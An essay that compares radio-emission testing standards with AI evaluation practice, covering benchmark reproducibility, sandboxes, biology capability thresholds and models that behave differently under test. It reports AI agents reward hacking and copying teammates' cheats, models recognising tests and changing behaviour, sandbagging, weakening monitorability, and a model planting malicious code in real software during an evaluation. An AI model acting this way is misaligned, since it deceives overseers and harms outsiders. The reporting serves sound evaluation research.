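In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff at AI developers, companies that use AI, and outside evaluators. The draft covers tests that software can run and grade.

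Under the draft, evaluators define what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark. They then design and document a protocol, including the prompts, the settings and the number of trials per question. They also track results and look for bugs. According to Princeton University, the reporting practices include stating statistical uncertainty, giving details of the evaluation, and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. It lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, as an emerging practice.

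The draft's statistics cover two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions. The draft warns that the analysis may leave out others, such as prompt format and the conditions in which the task runs. Much of the 6 points in the worked example represents these other sources. CISPR's uncertainty rule similarly leaves out the product and its cables. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task in their own work, want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement.

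In July 2026, the network published guidance under the name it had adopted in December 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and treats how evaluators grade answers separately from how they obtain them, whereas an EMC standard would normally fix both together. Evaluators should always grade different models with the same criteria and graders. They should hold the prompt constant when comparing how models respond to that particular prompt, but may need to tune the prompt and settings for each model when finding out what it can do, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are little indication of its ability.

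Tuning can lead to overfitting, where the evaluator finds settings that work only on the questions used to choose them. The network therefore recommends tuning on one part of the test, typically 70–80% of the questions, and reporting the score on the rest. On a small test, this makes the score less precise. If the evaluator in the worked example kept 25 of the 100 tasks for the final score, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone would double to 10 points.

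Under the guidance, evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, the exact version of the test code and the company hosting the model. Hosts can run the same model with different limits or at lower numerical precision, which may change its abilities. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, answers can vary with how the host groups requests.

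### Repeatable scores that mislead

A test can give the same result every time without measuring what people want to know. One Intercode puzzle required an online file that opened normally in a web browser but that the test computer could not reach. Both models failed all ten attempts. Other evaluators who copied the environment exactly would probably have got the same score of zero and learned almost nothing about the models.

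The Canadian institute found a less obvious case in Farsi. When the user's request was harmless, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even when someone had planted malicious instructions in a file. The team thinks the agents were worse at following the planted instructions in Farsi, partly because they more often failed to operate the tools. If so, the agents would appear less safe as their Farsi improved.

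Benchmark scores can also hide differences in how well models do useful work. The network's guidance warns that automatic grading can favour abilities that are easy for software to score. Suppose two models tie on an index of automatically graded benchmarks. If an organisation gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, one model might do much better than the other. Two laboratories could both reproduce the tie and miss this difference.

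Hand grading has the opposite weakness, because another organisation with different tasks and expectations of its staff might well find a different gap. Grading by a model would be easier to repeat, but the AI judges in the 2025 exercise tended to be more lenient than the human markers.

Tests of AI models also become too easy as models improve. The institutes acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably already too easy to separate the best models when they used them in 2024. The evaluator METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, from one hour to a full working day. Tasks that challenged the best models at the start of the year would probably be too easy by the end, and a person would need a day to attempt each replacement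 task once. EMC laboratories do not have this problem, because they can test new computers with the same receiver they used the year before.

### The shielded chamber and the isolated test environment

EMC laboratories use a shielded chamber to keep outside influences away from the measurement, and evaluators test AI agents in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, partly for the same reason. An agent with internet access might look up the answers, and a website that changes between two runs makes them harder to compare. The sandbox also has to stop the agent from affecting anything outside the test. This hardly matters for a desktop computer in a chamber, because the computer is going to run in someone's home anyway.

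A shielded chamber is also easier to trust than an AI agent's test environment. The laboratory can measure how well the steel blocks a signal, and the computer being tested does not try to get around it. An agent may try anything that seems useful for completing its task, including actions the evaluator never considered. During evaluations in 2026, agents acted on outside systems, as METR reported in August and Anthropic in October. Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

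But tighter isolation can make the test worse. In the 2025 cybersecurity strand, an automated scan of the transcripts found internet-access failures in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode puzzles. Simulated tools can also reveal to an agent that it is in a test. In the English fraud and leakage tasks, Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases where an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated, which may affect how it behaves.

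Before testing a model, evaluators could run a known solution to every task, much as a laboratory checks its chamber with a known signal. This would expose missing files and broken tools. Evaluators could also check that the sandbox blocks the connections it should, although this would cover only the routes somebody thought of.

### Rules for now and rules for later

Rules about records seem ready to become standard. Evaluators could always disclose the model version, host, prompts, tools, settings, budget and number of attempts, and keep the logs for anyone entitled to check them. Such rules take fairly little effort to follow and would still apply if the method changed. In the pilot, the institutes could explain a gap of 6.5 points because they had shared code and logs.

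Several scoring rules are also mature enough to use. Evaluators should use the same grader for all the models they compare, and check any AI judge against human markers in each language. They should say whether a score is an average or the best of several attempts, and report how much it varies between runs. They should keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final score, and check that every task is solvable.

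A second evaluator also needs access to the same model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that others can repeat an evaluation independently only if the tested version stays available after the developer releases an update. A developer could keep that version for a set period, much as a manufacturer can keep the computer that its laboratory tested. Evaluators also need enough time with the model. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, which leaves little time to rerun tests.

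Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that developers supply a packaged copy of the test environment so others can rerun the test. A result would count as reproducible if the measured property stayed stable under controlled changes, even if the outputs were not identical. This definition suits models well, but someone still has to decide how much variation is acceptable, and the joint exercises are too small to show what the limit should be.

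Fixed values for the prompt, temperature and token budget would be premature. The models in the 2025 exercise gained little beyond one million tokens, so a committee might reasonably have set the limit at 2.5 million. In later work cited in the network's guidance, the UK institute found that larger budgets raised success rates on cybersecurity tasks. That limit could therefore make a newer model look less capable than it is, and a standard that took years to write would be slow to change.

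EMC standards often require a search for the highest reading instead of a measurement at one fixed position, which suggests a way round the problem. An AI standard could likewise require evaluators to try several prompts and temperatures on the tuning questions, raise the budget until the success rate levels off, and publish the whole curve. This search would be less reliable than the one in the EMC chamber, because the technician knows from physics which few things to vary, while the number of possible prompts has no similar limit.

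The tasks are the hardest part to standardise. Other evaluators need them to repeat a test, but tasks that circulate widely can end up in training data, and models then score well because they have seen the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that keeps its test data hidden from models and starts with models that handle both images and text. This protects the test, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds the data. NIST is also moving away from common tests in some of its other work. Its August 2026 draft framework, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build their own evaluations in place of one-size-fits-all tests.

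Repeating an evaluation needs the most caution when it tests agents. The network left agent evaluations out of its first guidance because they raise further questions about the software around the model and the design of the sandbox. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will give agents particular attention in the next round.

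## How emission limits were set and what AI risk thresholds rest on

The desktop computer in the earlier example passed because its emissions measured 1.2 dB below a limit of 43.5 dBµV/m. To set such a limit, someone has to decide how much noise a radio can tolerate and how often a noisy product will be close enough to interfere with one, which a measurement method can't determine. CISPR publishes a method for setting limits, revised in October 2025. AI developers also set thresholds for how dangerous a model's abilities can become before it needs stronger safeguards, but they have much less to base a calculation on.

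### From a radio signal to an emission limit

The method in CISPR's *Specification for radio disturbance and immunity measuring apparatus and methods* (2025) starts with the radio that needs protection. An IEC database gives the weakest signal that a receiver at the edge of each service area should be able to use. It also gives the protection ratio, which is how much stronger than a disturbance the signal must be for good reception. Subtracting this ratio from the weakest usable signal, both in decibels, gives the strongest disturbance that can reach the receiver's aerial without spoiling reception.

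Next, a committee chooses a protection distance between the product and the receiver, then converts the permissible field at that distance to the equivalent limit at the test distance. The field halves when the distance doubles in open space, and it usually falls somewhat faster among obstacles.

This gives what CISPR calls the worst-case limit. It protects the receiver even if the product's strongest emission is aimed at the receiver while someone is listening on the same frequency. These conditions rarely occur together, so CISPR relaxes the limit according to how likely each one is. It acknowledges that every relaxation makes interference more likely, and aims to avoid a significant rise in actual cases.

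The estimates behind the relaxation can be rough. For frequencies below 30 MHz, CISPR's 2017 amendment to the previous edition assumed a radio that is on all day, a plasma television or solar inverter that runs for 8 hours, and an induction hob that runs for 2. Running for a third of the day corresponds to about 5 dB and a twelfth to about 11 dB, and CISPR settled on 6.5 dB. This calculation ignores the time of day. People tend to cook and watch television when their neighbours are also at home, so an evening listener probably gets less protection than the average suggests. The 2025 edition recognises that such events can be related, but the committee using the method still has to estimate how strongly.

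### A simplified calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a radio service at 150 MHz has a weakest useful signal of 50 dBµV/m and needs a protection ratio of 30 dB. The receiver is 10 m from the product, and the test takes place at 3 m.

permissible field at the receiver = 50 − 30 = 20 dBµV/m

worst-case limit at 3 m = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(10/3) = 30.5 dBµV/m

The relaxation in the example uses three of CISPR's 2017 estimates, although CISPR made them for lower frequencies. They are 6 dB for the direction of the emission, 5 dB for its frequency and 6.5 dB for operating time, or 17.5 dB in total. These are averages, with standard deviations of 8, 2 and 3.5 dB, so these factors will protect some listeners less. CISPR therefore subtracts a multiple of the combined standard deviation, √(8² + 2² + 3.5²) = 9.0 dB. For 80% confidence the multiple is 0.84, because 80% of a normal distribution lies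 below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, and the amount subtracted is 7.5 dB.

limit at 3 m = 30.5 + 17.5 − 7.5 = 40.5 dBµV/m

That is about 106 microvolts per metre. CISPR's full 2017 formula has ten such factors and a term for differences between units of the same product. The result is close to the actual American limit of 150 microvolts per metre only because of the inputs used, and other reasonable inputs would change it greatly. If the receiver were 3 m from the product, the limit would fall to 30 dBµV/m, which is less than a third of the field strength. At the original distance but without the relaxation, the limit would be 30.5 dBµV/m, so the relaxation, which is based on rough guesses about coincidence, more than triples the field the product may emit.

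The model also leaves out non-technical considerations, presumably including cost, which committees can weigh afterwards. A published limit therefore combines physics, estimates and negotiation.

Public complaints offer a check on emission limits, because people should report more interference if a limit is much too loose. But CISPR's 2007 edition warned that official complaints represent only a small part of all interference, and that digital radio was making them less useful. Interference makes an analogue radio buzz, but when a mobile phone loses its connection, its owner blames the network and moves elsewhere. CISPR suggested that radio service providers could collect data on reception quality instead.

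### The 80/80 rule for mass-produced goods

A limit applies to every unit, but a manufacturer tests only a few. CISPR (2007), in another part of the same specification, asks for 80% confidence that at least 80% of the units of a type comply. One way to check this is to measure a sample and require that

mean + k × standard deviation ≤ limit

The multiplier k is larger for small samples because a few units give poor estimates of both the mean and the spread. Calculated from the non-central t-distribution, which allows for both errors, k is about 2.02 for three units and 1.51 for five, and it approaches 0.84 as the sample grows. CISPR (2004) usually requires at least five units for this method, so a sample of three is useful mainly for showing the arithmetic.

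Suppose three computers measure 39, 40 and 41 dBµV/m against the limit of 43.5. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 1.

40 + 2.02 × 1 = 42.0, so the type passes.

Now suppose they measure 38, 40 and 42. Each computer is still below the limit and the mean has not changed, but the standard deviation is 2.

40 + 2.02 × 2 = 44.0, so the type fails.

If five units had the same mean and standard deviation, the result would be 43.0 and the type would pass. The manufacturer can pay for products with lower emissions, more consistent production or a larger sample.

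CISPR points out that the rule protects the consumer but gives little information about the manufacturer's risk. A type in which exactly 80% of units comply would pass only one time in five, so a manufacturer who wants to pass reliably needs a compliance rate above 80%. Still, if a company sold a million computers of a type that only just met the 80% target, 200,000 could be over the limit. This is acceptable because most of those computers will never be near a radio tuned to a frequency they interfere with, and the usual harm is a spoiled broadcast.

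The rule transfers poorly to AI models. Copies of a model are identical, so testing several of them would not measure how much its answers vary, and a user who is refused can ask again. If a model refused a dangerous request 80% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who asked five times would have a 67% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, but a determined user can also reword the request, whereas a computer's owner has no reason to try to make it interfere with a neighbour's radio.

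### Many products that each comply

Testing products one at a time does not measure their combined effect, and CISPR defines the worst-case limit for a single source. When emissions from unrelated sources of equal strength reach the same receiver, their powers add, so the disturbance is 3 dB higher from two sources than from one, and 10 dB higher from ten. In the worked example, ten products that each just met the worst-case limit, all 10 m from the receiver, would together produce 30 dBµV/m, but reception can tolerate only 20 dBµV/m.

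Real products do not all run at once or emit on the same frequency, so the sum is usually smaller. An annex to CISPR's 2025 edition considers a receiver surrounded by many sources, but it calculates the strongest disturbance instead of the total. The 2007 edition already mentioned a row of fluorescent lamps on one circuit as a possible cause of a single complaint.

EU law covers some combinations of equipment as "fixed installations", which the European Commission describes as sets of equipment assembled for permanent use in one place, such as wind turbines and airport baggage systems. A street of houses full of LED lights, chargers and solar inverters does not fit that description well. No manufacturer knows what the neighbours will buy, and nobody is responsible for the combined emissions.

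Radio amateurs are likely to notice a rise in background noise early, because they often listen for weak signals. They complained about interference in the European Commission's public consultation for its evaluation of the EMC Directive, but they had partly coordinated their replies. The replies are evidence that some listeners have this problem, but only weak evidence of how common it is.

A regulator could allow for many sources by lowering every product's limit. The correction is easy to calculate. If ten equal sources were typical, a reduction of 10 dB would compensate, but manufacturers would have to pay for it even in products that end up far from any other source.

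### Capability thresholds in biology

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with weapons that are not novel, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached it. The higher one covers novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

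These thresholds describe abilities in words, so the developer has to judge whether test results show that a model has the ability described. The table compares what supports that judgement with what supports an emission limit.

| Question | Emission limit | Biology threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | A radio signal of known minimum strength | People an attack might harm |
| How much is tolerable? | A protection ratio for each radio service | No agreed figure |
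| How does the test relate to real use? | Formulas for distance and bandwidth | A few trials with people; otherwise expert judgement |
| How likely is harm? | Rough estimates of direction, frequency and operating time | Very uncertain estimates of who would try and how far they would get |
| Does experience confirm it? | Complaints, which are becoming less informative | Too few attacks to learn from |

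To convert a test score into expected harm, a developer would have to multiply the number of people who might try to make a weapon, how much the model raises each person's chance of success, and the harm a success would cause. A biology benchmark measures none of these directly. It shows whether the model knows things that would help, but not whether a novice could use that knowledge.

### A trial with 153 novices

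One trial has measured part of the second quantity. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little experience access to an equipped biology lab for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

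The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the group with AI, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a considerable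 help.

The low success rates also made the trial much less informative than Hong and colleagues had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the three tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would take about 315 people in each group, or four times as many participants as the trial had.

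Even so, there was a large gap between the models' benchmark scores and their usefulness in practice. The researchers chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks, switching to some newer versions as they came out during the trial, and used them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Leading models were already beating experts on some of those benchmarks. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Converting benchmark scores directly into expected harm would probably have overestimated it.

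This does not settle the question for newer models. Participants started with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Anthropic made its judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2 more than a year after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and users' skills change. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in one way and harder in another. The researchers supplied the lab and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but they banned help from other people, which an attacker might get.

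A radio engineer can work out once how a field weakens between a product and a receiver, then apply the same formula to next year's computers. The equivalent step in biology depends on the model and the people using it. Running an eight-week trial for each new model would be slow and expensive, and the result might be out of date by the time it appeared.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

AI models that pass a test alone can also cause problems together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one automatic check was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents were told to report such a problem and forbidden to write code just to satisfy the check.

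When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. When the record contained a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and none of the code carried a label. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated was 12% by that same round.

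This is the closest AI counterpart to cumulative disturbance, but the mechanism is different. Each agent changes what the others do, whereas one power supply does not make the next one noisier. The cheating rate of an agent working alone is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a team. If the agents' cheating simply added up, 100 agents would produce about seven cheats, and a stricter limit on each agent could compensate. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

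The result may not hold widely. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and in most cases the experimenter planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect also faded in some settings, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. An evaluator would therefore need to test each model in a team similar to the one it will work in, and there are far more possible teams than models.

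### Precautions without an exact measure of harm

A threshold can be useful even when nobody can calculate the harm, as long as developers can use it to decide when to act. The AI companies that added safeguards to their models in 2025 did so because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and they did not need to know how much help the models gave. If the trial's findings hold for models of that period, some of those safeguards may have been premature. The downside was probably modest, mostly that models refused questions from people with good reasons to ask them.

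As a similar precaution, a CISPR committee can leave out any probability it cannot properly assess, so that the limit stays strict. Products usually emit less than the limit allows, and CISPR lets a committee relax the limit by at most 2 dB for that reason. An AI developer could likewise require evidence from a comparable model before relaxing a threshold on the grounds that novices would fail in the lab whatever the model told them. Under that rule, the results from Hong and colleagues would justify some relaxation for the models of mid-2025 but none for Claude Mythos 5.2.

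Acting early works only if the test gives a warning before the model becomes dangerous. A developer can allow for gradual progress by setting the threshold below the level of ability it fears, but this margin doesn't help if the next model passes both levels at once. Mowshowitz's doubt about sudden jumps is therefore more serious for this approach than uncertainty about the exact amount of harm.

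The burden a safeguard imposes also affects how much evidence is needed to justify it. Weak evidence can justify filtering some biology questions, but not withholding a model altogether. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model has a strong reason to demand better proof of danger, or to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour. More precise estimates would be most useful at the higher thresholds, where they are also hardest to get.

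A company using groups of agents could take some inexpensive precautions without knowing how far a cheat would otherwise spread. Vaid suggests that a system should label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents should reach the team before the code is accepted.

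## Products that perform differently under test

A manufacturer can lower a product's emission reading without lowering the energy the product gives off, usually through spread-spectrum clocking, which slightly and continuously varies the frequency of a computer's clock. The technique is legal and very common, but engineers have argued since 1994 about whether it protects radio users or only helps products pass the test. AI models raise a harder version of the problem, because some can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

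### The same energy with a lower reading

A clock is the regular pulse that keeps a digital circuit in step. If a 100 MHz clock never varies, its energy at that frequency sits in a line much narrower than the receiver's 120 kHz filter, and the receiver measures all of it. Suppose a designer makes the frequency move up and down over a range of 500 kHz, and the energy spreads evenly across that range. The filter now admits 120/500 of the power, so the reading falls by

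10 × log₁₀(500/120) = 6.2 dB

In the American test for home computers, a steady clock that measured 48 dBµV/m would exceed the limit of 43.5 and fail. The spread clock would measure about 42 and pass, although it emits the same total energy. Harmonics spread over a wider band, so their measured levels drop more. The fifth harmonic, at 500 MHz, covers 2.5 MHz, and the formula gives a reduction of 13 dB.

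The formula is idealised. *Effects of Spread Spectrum Clocking on Measured Noise Spectra*, by Matsumoto, Ishigami and Gotoh, shows that the peak reading falls only if the filter is narrower than the square root of the average rate at which the frequency changes. If the clock frequency in the example rises and falls 30,000 times a second and covers 1 MHz each time, the average rate is 3 × 10¹⁰ hertz per second, and its square root is 173 kHz. The 120 kHz filter is only a little narrower, so a real peak reading would probably fall by less than 6 dB.

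Kenneth Wyatt, an EMC consultant, measured a demonstration board with a 40 MHz clock. Spreading the clock's frequency lowered the reading by 6 dB at 40 MHz, 12 dB at 200 MHz and 15 dB at 440 MHz. When he measured the 200 MHz harmonic again through a 1 MHz filter, the reduction disappeared. Matsumoto and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could let the harmonics' power rise while the reading stayed within the limit.

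### Which receivers benefit

The test receiver's 120 kHz filter roughly approximates the radios the test is meant to protect. According to Wyatt, an American computer industry association endorsed the figure in 1977 after considering FM and television receivers, with some compromise on television. A radio with a channel about as wide as the filter picks up less energy from a spread clock, just as the test receiver does, so the lower reading reflects a real reduction in interference. An American television channel is 6 MHz wide and covers the whole 500 kHz spread, so a television picks up as much unwanted energy as it would without spreading.

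Art Wall, an FCC engineer, raised this objection as soon as engineers from the printer maker Lexmark presented the technique at a 1994 symposium. He questioned whether it was legal and asked for proof that it would not harm television reception. Hardin, Fessler and Bush describe Lexmark's tests in *A study of the interference potential of spread spectrum clock generation techniques*. They found no greater interference to television pictures and significantly less to the sound. The FCC also ran its own tests. In a 1995 letter quoted by Wyatt, it accepted that spreading could make interference "better or worse" depending on conditions, but expected no noticeable change in the overall risk. It added that the clocks in many computers already on sale were unstable enough to look much like spread ones.

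CISPR's receiver still had the 120 kHz filter as of 2022, according to *Interference of Periodic and Spread-Spectrum-Modulated Waveforms with Analog and Digital Communications* (Crovetti and Musolino, 2022), so a spread clock gets the same lower reading in international tests. Above 1 GHz the filter is 1 MHz wide, which removes some of the advantage. RF Essentials, an engineering website, calculates a 20 dB reduction at 2.4 GHz, but it assumes the 120 kHz filter. With the standard 1 MHz filter, the same formula gives about 11 dB.

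Digital broadcasting reopened the argument about spread clocks. A University of Hertfordshire study for Britain's radio regulator in 2000, which Wyatt also quotes, examined digital radio and television systems that divide a programme among many narrow carriers. A steady clock interferes with one or a few carriers, and the receiver can usually correct the errors, but a spread clock may interfere with so many that the receiver loses every programme in the group. The researchers thought broadband interference 20 dB weaker than the broadcast could do this.

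Hardin, Oglesbee and Fisher (2003), in *Investigation into the interference potential of spread-spectrum clock generation*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They found that digital television receivers tolerated 16 dB more of the same interference than analogue ones, and argued that digital viewers should have even less trouble than analogue viewers, who had had almost none. The two results are compatible because the Lexmark team compared digital receivers with analogue ones, whereas the Hertfordshire team considered how a spread clock compares with a steady one for the same digital receiver. Lexmark also had a commercial interest in the technique, because it licensed its patented version to chipmakers.

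Later studies disagree. Crovetti and Musolino cite seven papers that found spread clocks more disruptive than steady ones, four that found no remarkable difference and one that found them less disruptive. They analyse the problem with Claude Shannon's formula for the maximum data rate of a channel, which is bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise). A 5 MHz channel with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise can carry about 33 megabits a second. Adding interference with ten times the power of the noise cuts that to about 17 megabits a second if the interference covers the whole channel evenly. If it stays within 100 kHz, it can spoil only 2% of the channel, and a link with good enough error correction loses almost nothing.

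Wyatt thinks the charge of cheating is mistaken. He points out that manufacturers have sold billions of products with spread clocks, with few, if any, documented cases of one causing interference. That is decent evidence against widespread harm, but it is weaker than it looks because the Hertfordshire researchers expected the source of such interference to be hard to locate or even prove.

### How EMC tests limit gaming

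EMC rules deal better with products that emit less interference in the laboratory than in use. A dimmable lamp, for example, might emit little interference at full brightness and much more at half. A manufacturer that could choose the test setting would have a strong incentive to choose full brightness. But the technician must set the controls for the highest emissions, so the manufacturer gains little from a low-emission default setting.

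A manufacturer could also send the laboratory an unusually good unit, or one with filter parts that the shipped products lack. Testing several units from ordinary production makes it less likely that the results reflect an unusually good one. Authorities can buy the product in a shop and test it again, so a manufacturer that submits a specially prepared sample risks being caught.

None of these measures catches a spread clock, because it works the same way in the laboratory, the shop and the customer's home. The test is a poor measure of the interference some receivers pick up, and only changing the measurement would fix that. Ken Javor, another EMC consultant, made this point about the FCC's legal doubts in a discussion that Wyatt quotes. He argued that if the agency was worried about television, it should have considered a wider filter when it accepted 120 kHz.

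Ordinary electronics, such as a power supply, respond to voltage, load and temperature but cannot infer from them that they are being tested. Engineers wrote the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars to recognise official exhaust tests and make the cars behave differently during them. An AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Considering the possibility is a weak form of recognition, and a model might do so and still behave the same way.

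The institute's main concern is monitoring. Companies commonly have one model review another's actions and reasoning text, and stop the other model before it causes harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, its published account of the model's testing, uses a stricter measure. According to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that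 high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of suspicions that affected behaviour. A high score also does not show whether the model behaved better or worse than it otherwise would have. cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging that awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

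Counting how often a model mentions being tested can overstate or understate its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such comments rose by about 30% compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this more to a rise in refusals, and to how the model worded them, than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. The count can also be too low. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong overview, describes how Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos and Opus 4.7 on signals from their own reasoning text, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

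### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

Researchers had indirect evidence in 2025 that AI models behave differently under test. A training method that teaches models to reason about safety rules before acting substantially reduced scheming, but the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* reports that the improvement partly reflected the models' awareness of being evaluated. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

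The most direct result comes from a small experiment in November 2026. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut they were not supposed to take. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

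This is good evidence that the added sentence changed what Fable 5.2 did, but it doesn't show what happens when the model detects on its own that it is being tested. The sentence may also have worked partly as an instruction to behave well. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the change that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests.

Across a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, its low benchmark score is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

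A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which would undermine tests for dangerous capabilities. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises a December 2025 report from the AI Security Institute. The institute found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted, but had no evidence of them trying it spontaneously. Several generations of models have come out since that report.

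Models also mistake real situations for tests. During one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

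Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. A lower rate of bad behaviour fits both explanations equally well, so more tests of the same kind could not settle the dispute.

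### Remedies and their EMC counterparts

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. EMC laboratories have little need for this, because a computer doesn't emit less when its surroundings are strange. Realism also creates a risk with AI that it would not with a computer. The July incident weakened the case for connecting test agents to the real internet, because an agent may treat real people as part of the test.

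Checks on a model's internal representations might reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness, so these checks will probably become more important. An engineer can also examine a spread-spectrum clock more closely. Wyatt used a 1 kHz filter and found separate spectral lines 31.25 kHz apart, as the theory predicts. But nobody has a comparable theory of what awareness should look like inside a model, and Anthropic's method ends with a judge's score instead of a calibrated measurement.

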